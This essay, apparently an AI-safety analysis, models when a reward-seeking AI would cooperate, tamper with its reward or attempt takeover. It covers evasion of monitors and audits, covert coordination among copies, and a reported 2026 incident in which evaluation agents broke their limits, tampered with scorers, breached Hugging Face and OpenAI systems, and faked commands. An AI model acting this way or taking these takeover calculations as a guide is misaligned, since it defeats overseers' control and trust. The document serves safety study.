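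gain = (chance of success × loss avoided) − cost of the attempt − (chance of provoking people × extra loss if provoked)

An agent that removes humans no longer risks losing reward to an override, but it also loses everything they supply, such as electricity, hardware and repairs. If those supplies are worth more to the agent than the reward it expects to lose to an override, removing humans is worse for it than complying, even if removal takes no resources and is certain to succeed.

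Suppose full success is worth 100 points and the threat of an override lowers the agent's expected score by 5. Running an influence campaign doesn't itself lower the score. The campaign has a 60% chance of recovering 4 of the 5 points, but it also has a 5% chance of provoking people into an intervention that raises the loss from 5 points to 60. On average the campaign loses the agent about a third of a point, so the agent should comply. If the chance of provoking people falls to 1%, the campaign gains the agent nearly 2 points on average.

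Now suppose the agent needs nothing from humans and would lose all 100 points if it tried to remove them and failed. With a 90% chance of success, it would lose 5 points on average by trying. With a 99% chance, it would gain 4. But an influence campaign that always recovered 4 points without anyone noticing would do just as well. If influence recovered 4.9 points, removal would need a chance of success above 99.9% to beat it. A more capable agent would presumably be better at both, and Clark doesn't claim to know which would gain it more.

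Clark's argument assumes that the agent maximises its expected success at a goal, with no special aversion to risk. The goal must also be "settled", meaning that the agent sees no benefit in being overridden, either as evidence that its goal is wrong or as a way of catching its mistakes. An agent that plans only a short way ahead may ignore the threat of an override. If people rarely have reason to intervene, the threat reduces the agent's expected success too little to justify a countermeasure.

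The comparison also covers only a single round. Clark acknowledges that it leaves out an agent that first weakens people's defences and then removes them from power. This matters a great deal for the upper edge of the range, because influence could look like a peaceful substitute for takeover when it was preparation for one. However, Clark points out that employees and companies face a similar choice and almost never remove the people in charge of them. Instead, they lobby, withhold information and make themselves too big to fail.

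A reward goal fits the argument well, because a score can be high whether or not any humans are alive. Clark contrasts such goals with a goal of promoting human welfare, which would rule out killing humanity but might do little to protect the overseers. Clark estimates that the leading AI laboratories and their regulators employ around 20,000 people, or about one in 400,000 of the world's population. An agent that added up everyone's welfare would give little weight to the harm of manipulating so few people. A reward-seeking model would give it no weight, although it would have no reason to harm anyone except to protect its reward. *Reward button alignment* raises the possibility of an AI that keeps humans alive but domesticates them so that they press its reward button enthusiastically.

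### When an agent would want to keep the off switch

An agent that isn't sure of its goal may see human correction differently. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that wants whatever a particular human wants but doesn't know exactly what that is. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose an action and let the human decide whether to switch the robot off.

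Suppose the robot thinks an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting immediately is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If it waits for the human to decide, and she always decides correctly, she allows the action when it is good and prevents it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 6 on average. The robot therefore prefers to leave the switch working, because it learns something about its own goal from her decision.

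This preference depends on the human being a good enough judge. If she decides wrongly 40% of the time, waiting is worth only 2 and the robot gains nothing by it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. The robot also has to be uncertain about what the human wants, because if it is sure, it will defer only to someone who never makes mistakes. And if it could learn about its goal in some other way, it might disable the switch, find out what it needed to know, and then decide for itself. Developers can't simply make the robot as uncertain as possible, because its beliefs about its goal would then be useless for choosing actions.

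A reward-seeking model might be equally uncertain about what its grader wants, and might ask for guidance for that reason. But it wouldn't want to be switched off, because it would lose reward however good the human's reasons were. The robot in the game, by contrast, loses nothing when the human prevents a harmful action. Correction helps a reward-seeking model only when it leads to a higher score, for example when an overseer finds a bug before the final test. Clark counts such help as a reason to keep overseers, but expects it to matter less as an AI makes fewer mistakes. It would also stop mattering once the model could set its own score.

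### How a local seizure could spread

Suppose a model takes control of its score by locking a few engineers out of a datacentre. Their company can still cut off the electricity, so the model has to stop the company too. That alarms the government, which has more ways to respond, and overpowering one government alarms the others. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, an interview by Dwarkesh Patel, the researcher Carl Shulman makes the related point that people can physically destroy an AI's servers until it either no longer depends on humans or controls human society. On this argument, a model that seizes anything openly cannot safely stop partway, and a model that foresees this will either leave the datacentre alone or prepare for a much larger conflict.

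The fight could also start before the AI seized anything. Saklakov argues that people who expect an AI to attack will try to shut it down first, and concludes that no stable peace is possible if the AI would lose nothing by fighting. But this conclusion depends on the assumptions that each side knows the other's incentives and that people can only trust the AI or strike first. People could also offer it reward for cooperating, as under satiation.

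Quiet influence might spread for a similar reason. Clark notes that overseers intervene partly because of legal liability and political pressure, which come from the wider population. Influencing only the overseers would leave those pressures in place, so a model might also have to influence lawmakers and voters. That would take it much of the way toward controlling how society deals with AI.

The escalation argument fails if nobody ever discovers the seizure. It is easy to imagine the seizure going unnoticed when the score matters for only an hour, but much harder when it has to stay hidden from every audit and every successor model for a century.

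People might also notice that a model had tampered with its reward and decide not to stop it. If the model kept doing excellent work, its company could let it keep the high reward, but the company would have to believe that the model wanted nothing else. A model that has broken into one system could probably break into others, so most companies would treat it as a threat even if it was satisfied.

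The model might also frighten or obstruct those who could respond. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* observes that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when they could keep other forces from intervening. An AI might not have to defeat everyone either. This weakens the idea that using force locally must lead to a world war, but it gives little reason to think humans would stay in power, because the leaders of a successful coup end up ruling the whole country.

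Escalation also stops when nobody can respond effectively. If the model has removed everyone's ability to respond, it has already disempowered humanity. If it is too strong for any response to work, as in Bales's case of an AI with little to fear from humans, it might leave people alone. They would still govern themselves but couldn't make the model do anything.

### Authority that exists only on paper

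In some of these cases, people keep every legal right and every off switch but can never use them successfully against the model. Researchers could agree on everything that would happen in such a future and still disagree about whether the model had secured its reward without a takeover or had taken over peacefully.

People may leave an override unused for good reasons. Clark distinguishes trust from capture by asking why they don't intervene. They trust the AI if they have an accurate view of it and could stop it, but decide not to. It has captured them if it has distorted their information, limited their options or made it harder for them to act together. Overseers may be unable to tell which situation they are in, because in both the AI seems to behave well and nobody uses the override. Clark draws on the political philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are free only if they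 are more or less invulnerable to arbitrary interference, and that escaping it because those in power happen to like them isn't enough. On that view, captured overseers have lost some freedom even if the AI never harms them.

Shulman told Patel that humans could lose hard power over AI systems without knowing it, while still receiving good reports. They might find out only when they gave an order and the systems didn't obey, but they would have lost power earlier. Here, humans have power only if they could control the systems if they knew the truth and tried. They count as disempowered if humans in general permanently lose that ability, even if they still appear to be in charge.

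A model can protect its reward from humans without controlling them. If nobody can ever change the stored number that records its reward, people have lost control of that number, but they haven't been disempowered, because they can still run their countries, switch off other models and build new ones. They would be disempowered if the model had to deceive every inspector, steer every law about AI and secretly weaken every successor to protect the number, even if people still held elections and signed the laws.

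In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad mentions separating the meanings of disempowerment as one way to challenge the case for AI catastrophe. This is worth doing, but it can't settle how much a model must control to keep its reward safe. The definition also creates a difficulty for anyone who expects influence to replace takeover. If people might still discover the influence and end it, they remain in power, but the model still has a reason to want more control. If they could never do so, the model may have no further use for takeover because it has already disempowered them.

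## A worked calculation of where the range begins and ends

Simple arithmetic helps show when takeover would be a reward-seeking model's best option. The numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured them, and a real AI's options would be less clear-cut.

### Three options and two conditions

Suppose a model's reward runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is all the reward it could get over whatever period it cares about. It chooses once between three options:

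- Cooperation gives it an average reward of C. This is below 1 because graders make mistakes, some tasks are too hard, and developers may replace the model.
- A takeover attempt gives it 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. If the chance of success is p, the attempt is worth p on average.
- Securing reward without takeover gives it 1 unless humans later interfere, in which case it gets 0. If the interference risk is h, this option is worth 1 − h.

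Takeover is best only when p is greater than both C and 1 − h. The first condition means that takeover has to yield more expected reward than cooperation. The second is the same as 1 − p < h, which means that a takeover attempt has to be less likely to fail than humans are to interfere with a model that leaves them in power.

The table shows the value of each option in seven cases.

| Case | Cooperation | Takeover attempt | Securing reward without takeover | Best option |
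|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (p = 0.01, h = 0.8) | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.2 | Cooperation |
| Middle (p = 0.9, h = 0.3) | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 | Takeover attempt |
| Strong, closed range (p = 0.999, h = 0.0001) | 0.7 | 0.999 | 0.9999 | Securing reward |
| Strong, open range (p = 0.999, h = 0.01) | 0.7 | 0.999 | 0.99 | Takeover attempt |
| Middle, satiated (p = 0.9, h = 0.3) | 0.94 | 0.9 | 0.7 | Cooperation |
| Empty range, earlier (p = 0.6, h = 0.2) | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 | Securing reward |
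| Empty range, later (p = 0.95, h = 0.01) | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.99 | Securing reward |

The weak model cooperates because it would almost certainly lose a fight, and humans would probably find out if it altered its score. The middle model has only a 10% chance of losing a fight, but it has a 30% chance of losing its reward if it leaves humans in power, so it does best by attempting a takeover.

A takeover attempt by either strong model would have a 0.1% chance of failing. The first model protects its reward so well that humans have only a 0.01% chance of interfering, so attempting a takeover would be ten times as risky as leaving them alone. The second faces a 1% chance of interference, so an attempt would be a tenth as risky as leaving them alone. The capability range has therefore ended for the first model but not for the second, even though their interference risks differ by less than one percentage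 point.

Satiation changes C. If developers promise the middle model 99% of the maximum reward and it is 95% confident that they will keep providing it, C is 0.99 × 0.95, or about 0.94. The model then cooperates until its chance of a successful takeover passes 94%. The strong model with the 1% interference risk is already above that threshold, so the same promise wouldn't stop it.

In the last two cases, a takeover attempt's chance of failing falls from 40% to 5%, while the chance that humans interfere falls from 20% to 1%. Takeover isn't the model's best option in either case, but two cases don't prove that the range is empty. That would require showing that something similar holds at every level of capability.

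### How quickly each risk falls

Where the range ends depends on whether the chance of failure or the interference risk falls faster as capability grows. The middle model starts with a 10% chance of failure and a 30% interference risk. Suppose each step in capability halves the chance of failure and cuts the interference risk to a third. After one step the figures are 5% and 10%, and after two they are 2.5% and 3.3%, so takeover is still best. After three they are 1.25% and 1.1%, so takeover is no longer best and the range ends. If the chance of failure instead fell to a third at each step and the interference risk halved, the range would never end.

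Either risk might also stay above some minimum however capable the model becomes. Suppose the interference risk can't fall below 0.5%, perhaps because humans could always build another AI that exposes the tampering. In the first example, the range would still close at the third step, but it would open again at the fifth, when the chance of failure drops to about 0.3%. A model that leaves humans alone at one level of capability might therefore attack them at a higher one.

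The argument that humans always pose some risk to a model's reward amounts to a claim that h has a minimum above zero. The range stays open only if the chance of failure falls below that minimum. It might not, for example if equally capable AI systems defend humans. The range would then close for good once h fell below the chance of failure.

### The effect of time

If the risk of interference is 0.1% a year, the risk over T years is 1 − 0.999^T. That is about 63% over 1,000 years and about 1 in 9 million over one hour.

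A model that cares about the next 1,000 years would get only C = 0.37 without a takeover, so it would attempt one as soon as its chance of winning, p, exceeded 0.37. A model that wants reward only within an hour-long episode would need a takeover plan that fails less than once in 9 million attempts. Between these extremes, a model with a 95% chance of winning would prefer takeover only if it cared about more than roughly 51 years. With a 99.9% chance, more than one year would be enough.

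These figures exaggerate the loss because they assume that the model loses all its reward if humans interfere at any point. If humans interfered in year 900, the model would already have had 900 years of reward. If reward arrives evenly over the 1,000 years, the model loses about 37% of it on average. The 51 years in the earlier example would become about 103. Time still matters a great deal, but somewhat less than the simple calculation implies.

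### What Tarsney proves about power

Tarsney proves five propositions about agents whose goals are unknown. Each agent faces a finite series of choices and chance events and maximises its expected utility. Tarsney assigns utilities to outcomes at random, without favouring any outcome over another. He counts an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes.

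The first two propositions compare a position with a second one that offers everything the first does and more. A random agent is more likely to choose the second position if it adds some possibilities, and almost certain to choose it if it extends the agent's possibilities in every direction, as extra money or computing power might. The third and fourth propositions compare positions that offer different outcomes, where one has a wider range. A random agent is at least as likely to choose the position with the wider range, but it is definitely more likely to do so only if that range is wider in every direction.

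The fifth proposition is that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what such agents will tend to choose. Suppose there are three outcomes. One option lets an agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other two equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 60%, with 20% for each of the others. An easy-to-please agent that likes two of the outcomes does better with the first option, while a hard-to-please agent that likes only one does better with the second.

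Absolute power is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected utility maximiser would prefer any other position, because an agent with absolute power can get whatever it values most. Nobody has absolute power, so Tarsney also argues that nearly absolute power must be nearly as attractive, since a small change in what an agent can do makes only a small change in its expected utility. This continuity argument is not one of Tarsney's five propositions.

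All of this concerns how attractive it is to have power. Tarsney leaves open how likely an agent would be to seek power when its chance of success is limited and failure is costly, and thinks this is the most interesting thing to calculate. We know a reward-seeking model's goal, so the three-option calculation can give a partial answer. Tarsney shows that an agent will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach a position that extends its possibilities in every direction. For a model that can already secure its reward without takeover, "small enough" means smaller than h, the interference risk. If h is 1 in 10,000, the model should attempt a takeover only if the chance of failure is lower than that. Tarsney's result doesn't imply that any AI will reach such odds.

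### What sets the chance of success

An AI's chance of success depends on the world around it as well as on its own abilities. Tarsney makes a related point about worlds with many powerful agents, where nobody can hope for near-absolute power and seeking power is usually risky. In such a world, knowing that power is generally useful helps relatively little in predicting what an AI will do.

A takeover plan would probably have several parts that all had to work. If there were ten parts and each worked 95% of the time, independently of the others, the plan would work about 60% of the time. Each part would have to work about 99% of the time for the plan to reach the middle model's 90%, and about 99.99% of the time for it to reach the strong models' 99.9%. An AI with several ways to carry out each part could do better, but only if a failed first try didn't alert humans.

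Having more copies makes some of these parts easier. A few copies in one datacentre would have to break out before they could do much, whereas a million copies working across the economy might already operate many of the systems they needed to seize. But any copy could report the plan or give it away by mistake, so extra copies help only if they can coordinate. Developers might read any messages the copies send each other, though the copies may not need messages if each can work out what the others would do.

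The Cold Takes essay on why AI might aim to defeat humanity lists another common question, whether AI systems with different goals would keep one another in check. If they did, an AI's chance of disempowering humans would depend on its lead over its rivals rather than its absolute ability. That chance could stay flat for years while every system improved, or jump if the rivals joined the attempt.

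AI systems that guard humans can also affect the interference risk, sometimes with perverse results. The strong model with a closed range, for example, would rather tamper with its score than attempt a takeover. Suppose its developers introduce AI monitors that are very good at spotting altered scores, and the interference risk rises from 0.01% to 2%. If the monitors lower the chance of a successful takeover only from 99.9% to 99%, tampering is worth 0.98 and a takeover attempt is worth 0.99. Making tampering riskier has therefore given the model a reason to attempt a takeover. The developers can avoid this by strengthening their defences against takeover at the same time, or by raising C above 0.99.

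Human retaliation matters because p should count only takeovers that last. An AI that seizes control of every major government's computers has still failed if soldiers destroy its datacentres a month later. Weapons and power stations that people can operate by hand would make such a reversal more likely.

An AI that still relied on human labour would have to force or persuade people to keep working after a takeover, and those workers would have chances to sabotage it. New robots and automated factories could therefore raise the chance of a lasting takeover considerably, even if the AI became no more intelligent.

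### Why task length doesn't measure the chance of success

The best-known measure of progress in AI capability is the time horizon, developed by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert takes to complete tasks that METR expects the model to complete successfully half the time. It measures the difficulty of tasks the model can do, not how long the model can work on its own.

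Time horizons have grown very quickly. In May 2026, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's updated plot added far longer tasks and showed that some abilities were still growing exponentially.

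A time horizon can't be converted into a chance of takeover, so p isn't necessarily rising just as fast. Most of METR's tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and they are self-contained, with clear criteria for success that a computer can check. A takeover would be much messier, and its opponents would adapt. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when they were scored holistically instead of automatically.

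The 50% figure is also an average over tasks. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Even if takeover were a task of known length, we wouldn't know which third it belonged to. A model that already gets 70% of the possible reward also needs better than even odds of success to gain from attempting takeover. METR publishes 80% horizons too, but says that measuring 99% horizons would require many more tasks.

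Takeover also depends on judgement, where models have made less progress. In the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check success, and no AI can practise thousands of real takeovers and learn from the results. But an AI could still practise hacking, where success is checkable, and hacking would be useful in many takeover plans.

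There is some dispute about the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the estimated doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, a systematic error in the human completion times, as large as the typical difference between people, could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined how human completion time relates to difficulty for AI, using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The same proportional increase in the horizon therefore doesn't always represent the same increase in ability.

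In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares extrapolations from METR's benchmark with data on real work inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap is a good reason not to treat a benchmark horizon as a forecast of what an AI can do in an organisation, let alone against one. But the companies' figures don't put an upper limit on p, because takeover wouldn't have to resemble a single long office task, and an AI could divide much of the work among thousands of copies.

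### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation assumes that a successful takeover gives the model full reward, but fighting could destroy datacentres and power stations that it needs. If this damage reduces the reward from victory by a fifth, the middle model's takeover attempt is worth 0.72, which is still slightly better than 0.7. For the strong model with an open range, a 1% loss is enough to make leaving humans in power the better option. Damage from conflict therefore matters most at high capability, where the model has little left to gain, and it makes an upper edge more likely.

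A model also acts on its estimate of the odds, which may be wrong. If its real chance of success is 40% but it thinks the chance is 90%, it may attack below the lower edge, and humans will probably defeat it. Comparing many plans could make this worse, because the plan that looks best is often one whose chances the model has overestimated. A strong model might have to distinguish a 0.1% chance of failure from a 0.01% chance, with no previous takeover to learn from. In the calculation, the model also chooses only once, so it cannot wait for better odds.

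Finally, some risks remain after a successful takeover, since hardware can fail and AI systems that won together may fight each other. Risks that would be the same with humans in power, such as an asteroid strike, reduce the value of both options by the same proportion and don't change which is better. But a takeover can add risks, for instance by removing the engineers who kept the model's computers running. If the added risks came to 2%, the strong model with a 1% interference risk would do better to leave humans in power, even if its takeover were certain to succeed.

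## What warning signs each view predicts, and what has been seen

A model that could attempt a takeover today might do better by waiting. Suppose an attempt has a 60% chance of success now and would have a 95% chance later, perhaps because more copies will be running or because robots will have replaced the people who maintain power stations. Ignoring any reward in the meantime, the model should wait only if it has more than about a 63% chance (0.6 ÷ 0.95) of still being able to act later. If each month brought a 10% chance that developers would replace it, retrain it or discover its plans, it should wait if the better odds were four months away, but not if they were five months away. Any reward it could earn by cooperating in the meantime would make waiting somewhat more attractive.

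A model whose goals are limited to the present episode gains nothing from a takeover after the episode ends, so it has reason to take any illicit advantage it can get now, even a small one. We should therefore expect models that look only a short way ahead to misbehave often in minor ways, and models that look further ahead to behave well for long periods.

### Why reward-seeking might be easy to notice

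Alex Mallen, writing for Redwood Research, thinks that with many fitness-seekers, developers will probably see strong evidence of misaligned motives before the models become dangerous. Most fitness-seekers can't wait until humans put them in charge of everything, so the current task is their only chance to get what they want. Many also don't care whether they get caught after the task is over. Developers might see them cheat in new ways, which would suggest that they were looking for any way to score well.

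Some models might confess to dangerous motives in an "honest test", in which developers reward a model for giving evidence of them. A model that cares only about its immediate score has little reason to refuse, even if developers then withdraw it from use, whereas a schemer has good reason to stay quiet because withdrawal would end its chance of gaining power. But if developers withdraw every model that confesses and keep training until one doesn't, they may end up with a model that is just as misaligned but doesn't believe it will be rewarded for confessing.

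Developers also can't tell from misbehaviour alone what motivates it, since a schemer may cheat for reward too. Mallen thinks that noticing it may not make them stop, either. If each new kind of cheating is only slightly worse than the last, people may get used to it. This seems plausible, because developers already release models that they know cheat on tests.

Another difficulty is that AI systems increasingly do the checks for warning signs. Mallen worries about "Potemkin work", meaning work that looks good to whoever grades it but is actually poor. A reward-seeking model that audits another model has reason to make its audit look thorough, whether or not it finds anything.

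### The ratchet

The easiest response to a warning sign may make the next one harder to see. In Cotra's story of a company, Magma, and its AI, Alex, penalties for failed attempts mainly teach Alex to be patient. Magma also searches Alex's past actions for similar misbehaviour and builds artificial situations that might tempt Alex to repeat it.

Cotra expects this to greatly reduce the misbehaviour that Magma can detect. But Magma can only penalise what it finds, so Alex learns to aim for the score that will stand after all later corrections.

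Mallen calls this process a ratchet in the Redwood Research essay on satiation. It continues because developers want useful work from the model, so they train away the behaviour instead of pausing to find its cause.

Suppose 60% of the models a training method could produce cheat openly, 30% cheat only when nobody can catch them, and 10% never cheat. If developers reject every model they catch, visible cheating disappears, but three-quarters of the models that could remain would still cheat when nobody could catch them. Real training changes a model instead of picking one from a set, so it might turn some openly cheating models into honest ones. Cotra is pessimistic because she expects a model that cheats carefully to score at least as well as an honest one, and often better, so the rewards don't favour honesty.

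The ratchet could also change a model's motives. Mallen argues that when developers keep whichever model scores well in training and looks good on inspection, they favour models that deliberately try to do both. A model with longer-term motives, such as a schemer, would be more inclined to do this. If that is right, visible misbehaviour would disappear as the motive for takeover grew stronger, and the clearest warnings would come from short-sighted models, which have the least reason to disempower anyone.

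However, Mallen thinks early misbehaviour could give developers clear enough evidence to justify a pause, or safety methods that would otherwise seem too expensive. If they used the extra time well, they might be able to fix the motive rather than just hide the behaviour.

### What good behaviour can show

A reward-seeking model could become able to disempower humans without any change in its motives, for example if people ran a million more copies of it or guarded it less well. A long record of good behaviour may therefore show only that the model hasn't yet had a good enough opportunity.

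How strongly a clean record suggests that a model is aligned depends on the alternative. Suppose a model is equally likely to be aligned or to be a patient reward-seeker. An aligned model would get through a month of monitoring without raising suspicion 99% of the time, and a patient reward-seeker 95% of the time. A clean month would then raise the probability that the model is aligned from 50% to 51%. If the alternative were a short-sighted reward-seeker that monitors would catch half the time, a clean month would raise that probability to about 66%.

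Cotra points out that optimists and pessimists can expect to see much the same evidence. Researchers will find unintended behaviour in weaker models, train it out, and eventually stop finding it, whether safety training is working or models are learning to anticipate safety tests. Cotra thinks the two sides could cite the same evidence for years without agreeing, and that by the time the evidence is beyond dispute, a takeover attempt may be only months away.

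No safe experiment would settle the matter, because developers can't give a model a real chance to overthrow humanity. They could try to convince a model that it has such a chance, probably with another model's help designing the deception. If the model then tried to seize power, that would be very informative. If it didn't, it might be trustworthy or it might have recognised the test.

People deciding whether to deploy a model will also have strong reasons to read ambiguous evidence optimistically, because a model that only appears aligned could still cure diseases and make a company or country much more powerful. Cotra fears that only unmistakable evidence would persuade people not to deploy such a model, and that they may never get that evidence.

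### How the width of the range affects the warnings

If the capability range is wide, AI systems might enter it while still making many mistakes, and several generations of models might pass through it before one could reliably disempower humans. Some models would probably overestimate their chances and fail. We would then expect a series of failed attempts, with models increasingly trying to weaken the people who could stop them, not just to change their scores.

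These warnings depend on models being rash. If the first attempt comes from an overconfident model whose real chance of success is 5%, humans have a 95% chance of defeating it and learning from it, but that falls to 5% if models wait until they have a 95% chance of success. Satiation works by making a model hold out for better odds, so it should make a takeover attempt less likely, but any attempt that did come would be more likely to succeed.

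If the range is narrow, few models will be in it, and there may be no failed attempts before a successful one. Developers who see no attempts can't tell whether the range is narrow, empty or not yet reached.

If the range is empty, models should get better at cheating without trying to disempower humanity. The best evidence might come from a model that has gained more power than it needs to get a high score. A model that controlled a company's computers might only change its score, or it might also disable the monitoring, hide copies of itself and interfere with the training of its successors. The second behavior would be much more worrying, although some of those steps could also help a model hide an altered score from the next audit.

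An open attempt to disempower humanity would show that a model believed takeover was its best option, but it wouldn't prove that the range exists, because the model could have been wrong.

A sudden jump in capability would remove many of these warnings. If one model has a 20% chance of a successful takeover and the next has a 97% chance, there may be no model in between to make a serious attempt and fail. Better training could cause such a jump, but so could a company's decision to let an existing model run its datacentres.

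Developers may also deliberately give up some evidence by satiating a model. Mallen concedes that this means losing natural examples of subversion that could help convince the world of the danger and help researchers test safety methods. Developers might also become too ready to accept strange behaviour as a harmless preference. Mallen still thinks satiation is worth these drawbacks for some early models, and doesn't want to recommend increasing near-term risk to collect evidence. That seems right if satiation works, since preventing subversion is usually better than having good evidence of it. Satiation would not be worth it if it only delayed the misbehaviour until the model was too capable to stop.

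### The Hugging Face break-in

The most important evidence so far comes from July 2026, when AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Each agent's task was to exploit one particular weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code (a flag). Some of these tasks were impossible.

OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but the agents found a way to leave each other messages in a system for installing software. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents did this, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

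Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task, so they were not mainly looking for the answers. But they had read a paper about the evaluation and believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They started large joint projects to fool the scorer or tamper with it, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of these. METR used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, but didn't have time to check the classifications in detail. Nearly all the agents showed an interest in how the scorer worked, and this was the main motive for around 60%.

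According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its version of the scorer checked only for the right flag, not how agents got it, so the attack did nothing to improve their scores. This is a good example of a model taking drastic action because of a mistaken belief about its situation, and an overconfident takeover attempt might begin the same way.

From July 13 to 19, agents turned back to OpenAI's own systems and gained full administrator access to a research cluster that supported its virtual machines.

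### What the agents were trying to do

The incident fits several of Mallen's expectations. The agents were easy to notice, at least for anyone looking, because their activity had already caused an outage in early July. They also took the greatest risks on tasks they were failing. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board came from a set of 198 that none of its models had ever solved. It also found that complicated cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that training had reinforced this behaviour.

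The agents knew they were going beyond their task. Many reasoned explicitly that Hugging Face was out of bounds, and then joined in. A few refused, and others took part but refused to use certain tactics, such as emailing the owner of a private dataset from a hacked account.

It is less clear that the agents wanted reward for its own sake. They might have wanted to pass the evaluation because they had learned never to give up on a task. Their treatment of each other is also hard to explain if each agent cared only about its own score. Agents near the end of their runs set traps that would send the others information about the scorer after those runs had ended. Some risked ruining their own tasks by running experiments that could help only the group.

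Many of these volunteers thought they had already spoiled their chances of passing, so they had little to lose. One agent that still hoped to pass removed its trap shortly before finishing because it judged the risk to its own score too high. But METR found many other cases of agents helping their peers with no apparent benefit to themselves. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication started because agents generalised from training in which they were supposed to work together. The same training might explain some of the help they gave each other.

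The incident weakens one source of reassurance, Redwood Research's expectation that one copy of a reward-seeking model would report another if this earned it reward. It doesn't refute that expectation, because agents in this evaluation scored by submitting a flag and would have gained nothing by reporting anyone. But it does show that agents with separate tasks can cooperate on a large scale without agreeing to share a reward, and that a joint project can outlast the agents that started it. Short episodes are therefore less of an obstacle to an ambitious plan.

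None of this shows that the agents wanted to disempower humans. In the cases METR examined where agents tried to falsify records of their own actions, their stated reasoning was always about fooling the automated scorer, not people. Efforts to fool the evaluation process made up most of the activity on the message board between July 9 and the start of the attack. We would expect this behavior from a model securing reward without takeover. However, all the views predict it below the lower edge of the range. OpenAI also began shutting down the runs on the same day the agents gained control of the cluster, so we have little idea what they would have done with more time. METR's investigation didn't cover whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances.

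The conditions were also unusual. Most of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the models ran without the safeguards used in its products. In later tests, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's system prompt and surrounding software could make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the same evaluation. But about 5% of the agents were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, and the problem isn't limited to one company. In another post, OpenAI reports that the UK AI Security Institute identified 19 cases of models exceeding the limits of a routine cybersecurity evaluation that began in late July. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another lab's models.

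Cotra, who helped carry out METR's investigation, draws a much more alarming conclusion. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) compares the incident with the cheating known six months earlier, which typically involved a single agent editing a test or finding an answer file. Cotra feels that the incident is more than halfway from that cheating to a full AI takeover. Another jump of the same size might motivate agents to keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company. That group could recruit newer models, weaken the company's monitoring and gradually gain control of the company's AI development. Governments and armies might by then depend on the same systems.

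The comparison is persuasive about scale, cooperation and planning, but less so about motive, because a group that wanted only to beat a scorer might stop once it had done so. Cotra would presumably reply that a hidden group has to keep deceiving people to survive, whatever it originally wanted. Mallen similarly argues that agents which have already escaped monitoring will be inclined to cover up their actions, and that this could lead to more ambitious subversion. Whether cover-ups would escalate in this way is one of the main questions the incident leaves open.

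Cotra also says there may not be another warning this clear. The agents weren't trying very hard to deceive human investigators, but they had begun to develop ways to do so. About 7% of the records METR studied contained faked commands, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. The fakes METR found were obvious, small-scale tests, and more careful ones would have been harder to spot.

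METR could say something about the agents' motives only because it could read their reasoning. Without it, an attack meant to fool a scorer could look very much like one meant to gain power.

There was also so much material that METR's investigators had to leave much of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. These copies made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, the analysis did not make clear that an agent's behaviour was plainly malicious. METR found no evidence that the copies were lying, but it wasn't confident that it would have noticed.

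### How OpenAI responded

OpenAI missed some early signs. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and forbidden internet access, but the leaders who handled the outage in July didn't know how significant this was. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), the company cleared the message board, fixed the flaw that agents had been exploiting and resumed training. These steps didn't remove the agents' reasons for wanting to communicate, and two days later agents had rebuilt the board by a completely different method.

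OpenAI already used monitors of models' reasoning on many training runs, but not on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

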